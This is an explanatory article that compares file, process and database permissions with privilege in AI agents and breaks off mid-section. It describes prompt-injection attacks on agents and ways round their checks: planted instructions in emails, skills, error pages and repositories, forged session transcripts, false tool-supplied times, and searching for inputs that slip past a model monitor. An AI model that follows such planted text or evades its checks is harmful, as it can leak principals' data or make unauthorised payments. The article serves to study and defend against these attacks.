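# Privilege in AI agents compared with file and process permissions

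## How computers decide what a program may do, and what an AI agent adds

In computing, privilege is what a user or program is able and allowed to do on a system. Operating systems, databases and networks record most of it as permissions. A permission is a rule that lets a subject (a user, or a program running for one) perform a specific operation on a specific object, such as a file, a table or a network connection. For example, a payroll program might have permission to read the salary table. If no rule lets it write to that table, the database refuses any attempt to do so, whatever the reason for it.

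AI agents hold permissions of this kind too. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. It might search a mailbox, query a database and send a reply, with each step depending on the result of the previous one. The model chooses its actions based on the text in its context, so what an agent does with its permissions depends on what it reads. The records of a file system or a database don't show this dependence. Researchers disagree about how far this departs from ordinary access control, and their disagreement is hard to judge without understanding ordinary access control first. Until the discussion returns to agents, "privilege" here means permission.

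Access control began when many people started sharing one computer. Lampson wrote in *Protection* (1971) that its original purpose was to keep one user's malice or error from harming another, whether by destroying data, copying it without permission or using up the machine's capacity. He added that the same reasons apply if "user" is replaced with "program", since programs contain mistakes and sometimes come from people the user has no reason to trust. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder reported that many of the most widely used commercial batch systems of the time still had no way to keep a determined user from any of the information stored on them.

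### The access matrix

Lampson's model of protection is a table. Each row stands for a subject (his own word is "domain", an environment in which a process has certain powers), each column stands for an object, and each cell holds the set of operations that the subject may perform on the object. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* uses the vocabulary that has since become usual: subjects request operations on objects, and an enforcement mechanism authorises the requests. A small office might have this matrix:

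| | Supplier file | Ledger table |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing clerk | owner, read, write | (empty) |
| Bookkeeper | read | owner, read, write |
| Auditor | read | read |

A[s, o] is the cell in row s and column o. A request by subject s to perform operation x on object o succeeds if x is in A[s, o] and fails otherwise. When the auditor tries to write to the ledger, the system checks the cell for the auditor and the ledger, finds only "read", and refuses the request.

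Systems store only the filled cells of the matrix, because a full table for a company with a thousand accounts and a million files would need a billion cells, nearly all of them empty. The filled cells can be grouped by column or by row. Grouping them by column gives each object an access-control list, which records the subjects that may use it and how. The supplier file's list would name the purchasing clerk, the bookkeeper and the auditor. Grouping them by row gives each subject a set of capabilities, each of which pairs an object with the operations that its holder may perform. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names.

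Both forms can record the same matrix. An access-control list makes it easy to see who can reach a file, and lets the file's owner remove a name. A list of capabilities makes it easy to see what a given program can reach. Holding a capability is enough to gain access, but with an access-control list the system must first know who is asking, or the list protects nothing. In one of Lampson's illustrations, process number 6389 sends another process the numbers 31, 45 and 9, and the second process receives 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, which the sender cannot alter, so the receiver can tell where the message came from.

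Systems today use both access rules and capabilities. A program on a server can usually read local files because the files' access rules list its account, and can use a web service because it holds a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission. An access token that works for anyone who holds it is much like a capability, including the risk that someone could copy it and use it.

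### Limits on files, processes, connections and sessions

Unix and its descendants, including Linux, reduce a file's access-control list to three entries: one for the owner, one for a group of users and one for everybody else. Each entry has three bits, for reading, writing and executing. People write these bits as an octal number. Debian's manual page *chmod.2* lists the values as 400 for reading by the owner, 200 for writing by the owner and 40 for reading by the group. Mode 640 therefore lets the owner read and write the file, lets group members read it and gives everybody else no access.

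According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) first compares the user ID of the requesting process with that of the file's owner. If they match, it applies the owner's three bits. If they do not, it checks whether the process belongs to the file's group and, if so, applies the group's bits. Otherwise, it applies the bits for others. Only the first class that applies counts, according to Oregon State University's teaching material. The owner of a file with mode 040 therefore cannot read it, even if the owner belongs to the group that can. The process also needs permission to search every directory in the file's path. The superuser, the account with user ID 0, bypasses nearly all of these checks but, according to GNU's documentation, can run a file only if at least one of its execute bits is on.

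Databases set their own permissions on the data inside their files. The SQL statement `GRANT SELECT ON ledger TO auditor` lets the auditor's account read the rows of the ledger table. Inserting, changing and deleting rows each require a separate grant. If the owner adds `WITH GRANT OPTION`, the auditor may grant the same permission to other accounts.

Every running program, or process, has an owner, just as a file does, and carries user IDs. Arch Linux's manual page distinguishes the real ID, which determines who owns the process, from the effective ID, which the kernel uses to determine what the process may do. A child process inherits its parent's IDs, so anything a clerk's program starts also runs with the clerk's permissions. The one deliberate exception is a program file with its set-user-ID bit on, which runs with the effective ID of the file's owner, whoever starts it. This lets ordinary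 users change their passwords even though only the superuser may write to the password file. The Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* describes how such a program can switch its effective ID back and forth so that it uses the owner's permissions only when it needs them. The arrangement is dangerous because the program acts for one person with the permissions of another. Security researchers call the program a confused deputy if a caller gets it to use those permissions for the caller's own ends.

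A firewall applies rules to connections between machines. A typical rule lets the computer at address 10.0.4.7 open connections to the computer at 10.0.9.20 on port 5432, using the TCP protocol. The addresses identify the machines, and the port usually identifies the service (5432 is the customary port for the PostgreSQL database). A well-configured firewall drops any traffic that no rule covers. But a firewall that matches only addresses, ports and protocols can't tell what a connection is used for. If it allows connections to a web server on port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic, a program can use them to fetch a page or to send a confidential file outside the organization.

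Sessions limit how long permissions last. After a user logs in, a server commonly issues a token as proof of the login and stops accepting it after, say, fifteen minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen token or an unattended screen. Withdrawing a permission while it is in use is harder. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who revokes access to a file while someone has it open. Letting that person finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting off access at once may ruin the work in progress. Linux generally lets the work finish, because the kernel checks the mode bits when a process opens a file. A process that already has the file open can keep reading it after the owner changes the mode.

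A system also needs rules for who may change permissions. In Lampson's matrix, a cell can contain the entry "owner", and a subject that has this entry for an object can add operations to any cell in that object's column. Similarly, the Linux man-pages' *chmod(2)* says that a process can change a file's mode only if it belongs to the file's owner or has special privilege. Otherwise it gets an error. Saltzer and Schroeder call such controls discretionary and show why they make access awkward to analyze. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read file X, one must check O'Hara's present access, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions of X, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

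Delegation means passing some of one's permissions to another actor, and Lampson had already encountered its difficulties. He attached a "copy flag" to each entry in the matrix, because otherwise nothing would stop a partly tested subordinate program from giving away access to anything it could reach. The flag did not stop an outsider from giving its own permissions to the subordinate program, which Lampson illustrated with the example of cheating on a test. Under his basic rules, the program's supervisor could not prevent this.

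### Least privilege and the reference monitor

These kinds of rules don't specify how many permissions to give a program. The best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles is least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. They meant it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

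Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers must also be cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed. Linux's handling of open files departs slightly from this principle for convenience and speed.

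Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had asked what sort of mechanism could be trusted with the checking. The study was for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it, and which had to assume that some of them were hostile. His answer was the reference monitor. It compares each access that a program attempts with a list of what the user behind the program may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that implements it:

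- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it governs cannot alter it.
- It must come into play at every access, with no way round.
- It must be small enough to test, exhaustively if necessary.

If the three conditions hold, nobody needs to examine the thousands of other programs on the machine to know what they can reach. Even a badly written or malicious program is confined to the accesses on its user's list. The conditions also addressed a weakness that Anderson saw in the systems of his day. Successful attacks depended on a forbidden access, made either by the attacker's program or by the supervisory part of the operating system on the attacker's behalf. Many systems checked the accesses of user programs but not those of the supervisor.

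A reference monitor decides whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object. It does not check whether the operation is a good idea or control what happens to the information afterwards. For example, an auditor with permission to read the supplier file can read it aloud over the telephone. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of attempts to keep "strings" on information after its release, but they found such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete. One of these systems, ADEPT, labelled every new file with the highest secrecy level among the data that went into it.

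An ordinary program's permissions may allow more than the program does. This gap is often tolerable because people can inspect the code. For example, a reviewer can read the code of a backup program and see that it copies files to one place and does nothing else with them.

### The agent loop

With an AI agent the code supplies much less. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, take over a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, by which an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Around the model sits the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its requests. The input is the context: all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next action. Their running example is a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. It goes like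 this:

1. The user's message reaches the harness. (An incoming email or a timer can start the process just as well.) The harness collects the history of the conversation, any stored notes about the user, such as the town where the user lives, and a description of each available tool. It joins these to the request, and the result is the first context.
2. The harness passes the context to the model, which returns a piece of text. If the text contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the harness carries it out. Here the first call asks a weather service for the forecast.
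3. The harness adds the forecast to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's next choice, made with the forecast in view, is a call that writes the figures to a spreadsheet.
4. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a fixed maximum. The harness then sends the user a closing message.

The model produces text and the harness acts on it, so the model never opens a file or a network connection itself. The harness is an ordinary program with a user ID and a set of credentials. When it carries out a tool call, the kernel, the database and the firewall apply the same checks as they would to any other program, so this part of access control has not changed since Anderson.

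An AI agent's requests do not follow a sequence of calls that a programmer has written down. Pirch and colleagues observe that even a "skill", a stored description of how to do a certain job, does not fix the sequence, since one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that there is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect composes new programs as it goes. A reviewer therefore cannot vouch for the agent by reading a program, as they could for the backup program.

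A written instruction, such as a line in the context that forbids the agent to send supplier data outside the company, works only by influencing the model. It neither grants nor removes a permission, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text in the context can override it. If the harness holds a credential for sending email, the mail server will accept a message containing that data regardless of the instruction.

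Later text can come from anywhere the agent reads, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, the model follows text in that material as if it were an instruction from its user. In Lampson's message system, every message arrived with a number that its sender could not forge, but the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context. An agent also cannot simply ignore outside text because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, it must follow a tool's documentation to use the tool.

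### An agent that handles supplier invoices

In a hypothetical example, a medium-sized company has an agent that handles invoices from its suppliers. The company is the principal, the party that the agent acts for and that answers for the agent's actions. The agent reads a mailbox that anyone can write to, a folder with each supplier's contract and bank details, and the ledger table where the bookkeeper records orders and payments. It can send email, request web pages and make payments of up to 5,000 euros each.

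On an ordinary morning, the bookkeeper asks the agent to process the new invoices. The model calls the mail tool, and the harness adds the messages to the context. One of them contains an invoice for 1,840 euros. The model calls for the supplier's file and compares the bank account with the one on the invoice, then queries the ledger to check that the company ordered the goods and has not yet paid for them. Everything matches, so the model makes one call to pay the invoice and another to send the supplier a confirmation, then moves on to the next invoice.

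Set down in the traditional way, the agent's permissions are these:

| Kind of limit | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Process | Its own account, `invoice_agent`, without superuser rights; any program it starts inherits the account |
| Supplier folder | Read only: the files have mode 640, the purchasing clerk owns them, and the agent's account belongs to their group |
| Ledger | `GRANT SELECT ON ledger TO invoice_agent`, without the grant option; it cannot add, change or delete rows |
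| Mailbox | A token for reading every message in the invoice mailbox and for sending from its address to any recipient |
| Network | Outgoing connections to the database server on TCP port 5432 and to any address on TCP port 443; no incoming connections |
| Payments | A credential at the company's bank for payments of up to 5,000 euros each, to any account |
| Session | The mail and bank tokens expire after eight hours, and the harness obtains new ones each morning |
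| Changing permissions | None: it owns neither the folder nor the ledger, and cannot alter its own limits at the bank |

This list of permissions is reasonable by the usual standards. Each permission serves the job, the agent cannot change the records it relies on, and something other than the model checks every access. A conventional invoice program might well run with the same permissions.

Suppose a stranger emails the mailbox and gives a plausible reason for wanting the bank details of the company's other suppliers. The agent may read the supplier folder and send email to anyone, so if the model goes along with the request, both tool calls pass every check in the table. Whether it goes along depends on the model and the wording of the message, and the table covers neither. The 5,000 euro limit also doesn't cap the total paid, because the bank checks each payment separately and twelve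 payments of 4,900 euros come to 58,800. The mail server likewise treats an email that accepts a supplier's higher price the same as any other message.

There are three views of how an agent's list of permissions relates to its privilege. The first is that the list defines the agent's privilege if software outside the model enforces it, because an agent can be governed like any untrusted program. Pirch and colleagues, for instance, treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel that checks its requests. The second is that permissions should belong to the task, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues argue, the smallest sufficient set is known only once someone has said what the agent is to do. The third is that the list is only a starting point, because privilege includes everything the agent can bring about, directly or through other programs and people. Security researchers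 call this the agent's authority.

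## First view: an agent can be governed like any untrusted program

Operating systems don't depend on programs behaving well, and people who hold the first view think an AI agent's security needn't depend on its model behaving well either. If software outside the model checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows, a manipulated model can do only what its permissions allow. In this section, "privilege" means permission.

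Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, tells its customers that the controls they already have, such as least privilege, isolated networks and logging, apply to agents too, because the customer's own code carries out the tool calls.

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, have turned the argument into guidance for companies. "The model is never the control," they write, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They would limit what each user can see through the company's existing access system rather than through a written instruction to the model. When the agent looks up records for a user, the query runs with that user's permissions, and software filters the results before they reach the model. A separate policy engine checks each tool call and refuses it unless a rule allows it.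 High-impact actions need a person's approval, however confident the model seems.

Some practitioners already work this way. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix said that his agents may connect only to specific ports on a specific target. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at Gartner, said that companies can isolate an agent with ordinary network segments and firewall rules: "We've been doing this for decades." These opinions come from people who work in security, some of them for companies that sell it, so they show that the approach is familiar but not that it is sufficient.

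This approach would tighten two entries in the invoice agent's list of permissions. The mail server would deliver the agent's messages only to addresses in the supplier folder, and the bank would cap the agent's total daily payments as well as each payment. A stranger who asked for other suppliers' bank details would get nothing, even if the model wrote a reply, because the server would refuse to send it. The daily cap would stop the run of twelve payments.

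### The model as user, the harness as kernel

Pirch and colleagues match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system one by one. System calls, in the third row, are the fixed set of requests a program can make to the kernel, such as a request to open a file.

| Agent | Operating system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Harness | Kernel | Mediates access to resources |
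| Tools | System calls | Interface to functions |
| Skills | Programs | Units of work |
| Context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Storage | Persistent storage |
| Gateway for messages | Network | Communication |
| Timers | Scheduler | Decides what runs when |

In this comparison, the model is the user, even though it acts for one, because users make mistakes and fall for tricks. If someone opens a phishing email and installs a malicious program, a well-designed operating system should still protect the other accounts on the machine. Pirch and colleagues expect the same of a harness because they think making models resist manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future.

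The table describes how agents ought to work more than how they do. In an operating system, the kernel enforces the boundaries, and user programs cannot interfere with it. In many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues consider, tool execution, memory management and file access all run inside one application at one level of trust, and some of the rules exist only as text that the model reads.

To see how far current agents fall short, they compared four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw is a popular general-purpose assistant. IronClaw is a reimplementation of the same idea with security as its main aim, and Nanobot keeps its core loop to under 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, leaves OpenClaw unmodified and runs it inside a locked-down container. The comparison covered nine protection mechanisms:

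| Mechanism | What it does in an operating system | What the four agents have |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface | Makes programs use system calls to reach files and devices | No fixed interface; NemoClaw restricts file paths and hides credentials, but a skill can still replace a trusted tool |
| Process isolation | Gives each process its own memory | Nothing: all tool calls in a session share one context |
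| Sandboxing | Shows a program only the resources it may use | Full in NemoClaw, partial in the others |
| Application privileges | Gives each application only the permissions it needs | Little; IronClaw has four coarse permissions |
| Network filtering | Blocks connections that no rule allows | Full in NemoClaw, a list of allowed addresses for tools in IronClaw, nothing in the other two |
| Language-based hardening | Rules out common memory errors through the choice of programming language | Partial in IronClaw, which uses the language Rust |
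| Minimal trusted core | Keeps the code that security depends on small | Nanobot only |
| System logging | Keeps records that ordinary programs cannot alter | Partial in NemoClaw; most agents keep a plain log file that tools can overwrite |
| Data execution prevention | Stops the processor from running data as code | Partial in IronClaw and NemoClaw |

Pirch and colleagues then ran sixteen attacks, some through chat messages and some through malicious skills, with up to three attempts at each. They monitored the agents' actions through the operating system's kernel so they didn't have to rely on the agents' replies. All sixteen attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, eleven against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw because it lacks the features they exploit.

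The best evidence for the first view comes from five attacks on the host machine, such as stealing credentials or overwriting the agent's code. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none of them. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, stopped all five, and IronClaw and NemoClaw stopped four each. All four agents used the same model, so the difference must lie in the software around it. None of the agents had any protection against giving one user's secret to another or sending messages to outsiders on request, and all four did both.

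The researchers also repeated the attacks on two of the agents with other models. With GPT-5.5, only five of the sixteen attacks still worked on OpenClaw, though the researchers did not adapt their prompts to the new model. On IronClaw, six of the original seven worked. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That conclusion fits IronClaw better than OpenClaw, whose harness enforces so few limits that the outcome depends heavily on whether the model refuses. A supporter of the first view would take this as a reason to put the limits in the harness.

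According to Pirch and colleagues, sandboxing and filtering of communications transfer to agents largely unchanged. Other mechanisms need adapting. Process isolation, for instance, would mean giving each tool call its own small context, with only the data it needs and labels showing where the data came from. Application privileges would mean that each skill declares its permissions in advance, as a phone app does, so a weather skill would have no access to email. The weakness of this scheme, already seen on phones, is that people tire of permission requests and approve too much.

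They also think some agent capabilities stay insecure by design. The clearest example is that agents have no equivalent of data execution prevention, which lets a processor mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run anything in it. Instructions and data reach a model as the same kind of text, and current models can't reliably tell them apart. Defences against prompt injection try to separate the two, but Pirch and colleagues do not consider them a robust boundary. They recommend labelling untrusted text and checking tool calls outside the model, which limits the damage without removing the cause.

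### A checklist of 116 mechanisms

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms, spanning 19 subsystems, from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. This method can reveal protections that nobody has thought of building into an agent, which a list based on the agent's own parts or on known attacks would miss.

The kernel runs in Ring 0, the processor's most privileged mode. The title refers to the finding that, by default, anything the model outputs runs with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. Li and colleagues examined the documentation and source code of five agents: the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google), and the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT. Their map covers only the software and resources around the model, which they treat as the processor,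 whereas Pirch and colleagues treat it as the user.

Each mechanism received one of four main verdicts:

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | 11 | Works essentially as in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another path avoids | A limit on directories that only the file tool applies |
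| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Changed in meaning | 14 | Exists, but works differently | Resuming a session, which restores text and not the state of the work |

These four add up to 116. Li and colleagues also use a fifth label, "novel", for problems with no operating-system analogue. The nine mechanisms with this label already have one of the four verdicts, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

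Only four of the eleven mechanisms that carry over are protections: sandboxing, virtualization, separate memory for each process, and hooks (code that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call). All four work at the boundary between the agent and its host machine. Inside that boundary there is very little protection. All six mechanisms for limiting resource use are missing, as are nine of the twelve for files. A sandbox around the invoice agent would protect the rest of the company's computer, but the agent would still read strangers' emails and make payments in the same context and under the same account.

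Li and colleagues attribute the gaps to history. Operating system designers added each protection in response to a specific threat, over about five decades, and assumed that a running program might be hostile. Agent developers built the matching functions in about three years and treated the model as a cooperative component.

Li and colleagues see the sixty-five missing mechanisms as places where developers could build a protection outside the model. They judged existing defences by Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor and found that rules in the prompt meet none of them. A sandbox on the host meets all three, and so do two kinds of policy engine that check tool calls against formal rules. On this point they agree with Rittenhouse and Johnson. They criticise developers for not applying the lessons of operating systems inside the agent, which is compatible with the first view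 that developers could do so.

The totals need some care because they count a missing debugger as much as a missing privilege boundary, and a textbook that divided the subject differently would give different numbers. Experiments support 25 of the verdicts, and other published work supports 10, including three of those 25. The remaining 84 rest only on analysis of documentation and design. Some of the gaps also reflect the usual practice of running coding agents under a developer's own account. Li and colleagues record that agents have no user identity of their own, but the invoice agent has its own account, and the kernel and the database enforce that account's limits without help from the harness.

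### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues tested part of the map with thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They chose 25 mechanisms, mostly ones where the documentation was unclear about whether code or prompt text enforced a limit. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The agents ran headless, which means they received their task on the command line with nobody there to answer questions. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

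In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model chose. In other runs, the real model chose the tool calls, and the researchers repeated each of these set-ups five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container afterwards.

Sixteen of the 25 mechanisms behaved as the analysis predicted. Seven needed a more precise description, and two moved from "missing" to "degraded" because a weak version of each existed.

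The most important result for the first view is that access checks sat in individual tools, not in the process as a whole, so when one tool blocked an action, the agent could often carry it out with another. A kernel checks a process's request to open a file whichever part of the program makes it. By Anderson's standard, these agents fail on complete mediation. A supporter of the first view can reply that the remedy is to move the check down to a level that every action must pass through. NemoClaw does roughly this by putting the whole agent in a sandbox.

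Another experiment tested sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a job. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the agent's working directory if and only if its parent could. Child processes on Linux inherit their parent's user IDs in the same way, so this is a failure of least privilege more than a departure from how operating systems work.

Sometimes the model compensated for a missing check, though no mechanism guarantees that it will. When another process changed a file while an agent was working on it, most of the agents' tools would have overwritten the change. With the real model controlling the agent, the change survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or added to the end of it.

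The experiments test whether a limit holds, and Li and colleagues don't report how often attacks succeed. Even when all five results are identical, the true rate could still be as low as 57 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The experiments cover specific versions of three products, with one model and no person present to approve or refuse an action. Li and colleagues chose the 25 mechanisms deliberately, so the results can't confirm the 84 verdicts that rest on analysis.

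### Five problems with no operating-system counterpart

Li and colleagues name five problems that existing operating-system defences do not solve, because each defence relies on a property that agents lack. If they are right that these are a new kind of problem, the first view is hard to defend.

An operating system's kernel records what programs do in an audit log that those programs can't change. An agent's record is its transcript, which is stored in ordinary files that its own tools can reach. Two of the three coding agents could rewrite their transcripts in the most permissive mode, so someone investigating a strange payment by the invoice agent could not rely on the transcript. But the bank and the mail server keep their own records, and a harness could send a copy of every tool call to a log that accepts additions but no changes. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of log.

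Restored sessions have a similar weakness. To resume earlier work, an agent loads the saved transcript into its context. All three agents loaded a correctly formatted forged entry as if the user had written it, in eight out of eight runs each. An attacker would first need write access to the user's files. The agents also did not restore the earlier session's permission mode, so the forged entry could influence the model without adding to its permissions. A harness that verified the transcript before loading it would prevent this.

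Agents also have no trusted clock. The date reaches the model as text, which can be false. In 30 runs with a false date in a note, no agent changed its actions, because each checked the machine's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. The invoice agent might therefore miss a payment deadline, but it couldn't use an expired bank token, since the bank checks expiry by its own clock. The obvious remedy is for the harness to supply the time and make any check that depends on it.

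Error messages are harder to deal with. An operating system reports a failure as a code, and the programmer has decided in advance how the program responds to each one. When an agent's tool call fails, the model usually receives a message in ordinary language. If a supplier's website returned an error page telling visitors to send their invoices to a different address, the model might do so. Li and colleagues suggest that the harness handle standard errors before the model sees them. This would protect the error channel, but the agent would still have to read emails and invoices, which can contain the same instruction.

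The last of the five problems, and seemingly the least serious, is that agents spend money as they run. Providers charge for models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. A program that reaches its operating system's limits on memory or processor time fails or slows down, but an agent that uses too many tokens leaves its owner with a bill. Li and colleagues say there is no existing limit to copy, but they propose stopping the task when its token budget runs out, which is an ordinary quota applied to a new unit.

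So four of the five problems show that the work is unfinished, and they call for the kind of remedy that the first view recommends: a log, a check, a clock or a quota outside the model. The problem with error messages shows a limit of the view, because it is part of the wider problem that a model takes direction from what it reads. Software outside the model can restrict what the agent does after reading something, but the text still affects what the agent chooses within those restrictions.

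Using another model to supervise those choices would weaken the guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly refuses forbidden actions 99 percent of the time, attackers can search for inputs that fall in the other 1 percent. A fixed rule avoids this problem, but it needs something definite to check. Such a rule is difficult to write when an agent works a web browser by clicks and keystrokes, since a rule about clicks often can't distinguish reading a page from deleting an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages between the browser and the website, where the meaning of an action is clearer. AWS also qualifies its advice elsewhere, describing traditional practices as necessary but not enough for agents, because ordinary authorization relies on predictable requests and well-defined interfaces.

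The tightened rules for the invoice agent have the same problem. They don't stop the agent from emailing a genuine supplier to accept a higher price, because the supplier's address is on the list and the mail server has no rule about prices. The company could forbid the agent from sending any email, but then the agent couldn't confirm payments. A more exact rule would have to depend on what the bookkeeper asked the agent to do that morning, which the agent's standing permissions don't record.

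## Second view: permissions should belong to the task

People who hold the second view want to write that more exact rule. Software outside the model would still check every tool call, but against permissions that cover one task and expire when it ends. The agent's account would only set the maximum permissions a task could have. In this section, "privilege" again means permission.

Most organizations attach permissions to jobs. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives a set of permissions to a role, such as bookkeeper, and then gives the role to people. Attribute-based access control adds conditions based on the circumstances, so a system might open payroll files only to finance staff and only during working hours.

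Cisco, which promotes an identity framework for agents, uses the example of an agent ordering a laptop for a new employee to show how roles can fail. If the agent has the employee's permissions, it can't see the budget and can't proceed. The finance manager's role lets it place the order, but also lets it read payroll data and confidential forecasts.

An administrator could fix this with a special role for buying laptops. Microsoft recommends something close to that in *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026), where each agent gets a managed identity and a role with as few permissions as possible. This works well for an agent with one job.

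The difficulty comes when one agent does many different jobs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store projects in repositories. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. But the next task may be to fix code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

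An account that serves several tasks must hold every permission that any of them needs, so the agent has all of those permissions during each task. The more varied the tasks, the more permissions the agent holds that its current task doesn't need. An administrator also can't work out which permissions a task needs by reading a program, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes.

Matt Silverlock takes this argument furthest in *The Agent Access Model*. He works at Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network and computing platform his design would run on. He defines an agent as a single run for a single task, and argues that credentials made for long-lived software outlast such a run, so a thief can reuse them. Agents also work too fast for controls designed around the speed of people. An agent with a database connection and an open route to the internet can copy a table to an outsider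 before those controls react. Silverlock would check every action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources the run has already accessed.

Excess permissions are much older than agents, though. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which follow fixed scripts, had more permissions than they needed. Excess permissions are more dangerous in an agent because a stranger can exploit them by placing text where the agent will read it. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

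### Five levels of least privilege

A task can need a tool without needing everything the tool can do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, therefore apply least privilege at five levels. The examples here are for the invoice agent:

| Level | What the limit controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the model can see | No payment tool when the bookkeeper only asks whether a bill is still open |
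| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | No payment before the ledger check |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount | Payment only to the account in the supplier's file |
| Data returned | How much of a tool's output reaches the model | One order from the ledger, not the whole table |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | No payment permission for a sub-agent that only reads invoices |

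Developers often limit only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents. The frameworks let developers restrict the available tools, but by default they did not check whether each call was authorized.

A check at all five levels needs more information than the subject, object and operation in Lampson's matrix. Surapani and colleagues add the call's arguments, the scope of what the user delegated, the time and session, and the origin of the content that led to the call. They also replace the single subject with a chain of principals, from the person who gave the task to the agent or sub-agent that makes the call.

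For the payment of 1,840 euros, the chain runs from the bookkeeper, under the company's policy, to the agent. The operation is a payment, the object is the company's bank account, the arguments are the amount and the recipient, and the scope is this morning's invoices. The amount came from a stranger's email, and the recipient's account number came from the supplier's file. These sources matter because an email can contain a claim that money is due without giving anyone the authority to pay it.

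Surapani and colleagues point out that a "support assistant" role covers permissions that should vary with the customer and the ticket. Attributes can express these differences, but the purpose of a call is also an attribute. If the model supplies it, the check relies on the program it is meant to control. The researchers recommend using roles to set broad limits and adding narrower permissions for each call.

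### A rule for one invoice

Suppose that the 1,840 euro invoice comes from a supplier called Keller Paper. Before the agent acts on it, software outside the model combines the bookkeeper's request with the supplier's file and the ledger to produce this rule:

- The agent may read Keller's file and Keller's rows in the ledger.
- It may pay 1,840 euros once, to the account in Keller's file, if the ledger shows an unpaid order for that amount.
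- It may send the standard payment confirmation to Keller's address on file.
- The harness refuses every other call.

Three possible tool calls show how this differs from the agent's standing permissions:

| Tool call | Standing permissions | Task rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,840 euros to the account in Keller's file | Allow | Allow: the account and amount match |
| Pay 4,900 euros to an account named in the email | Allow: the amount is below 5,000 | Refuse: neither the account nor the amount matches |
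| Email Keller to accept a higher price | Allow: the agent may email suppliers | Refuse: the text is not the standard confirmation |

The second call shows the difference most clearly. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a spending limit of 500 dollars. A user who asks an agent to pay 100 dollars hasn't allowed it to pay 499, even though that is within the limit.

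The rule stops the third call only because it specifies the exact text of the email. A rule that named just the recipient would let the agent accept the price. The word "once" also matters, because a checker that looked at each call separately would approve the same correct payment twelve times. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call and keeping to least privilege over a whole task. A system can authorize every call and still use more privilege than the task needs.

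### Where the rule comes from

Nobody has time to write such a rule by hand for every request. Three research systems produce it in different ways.

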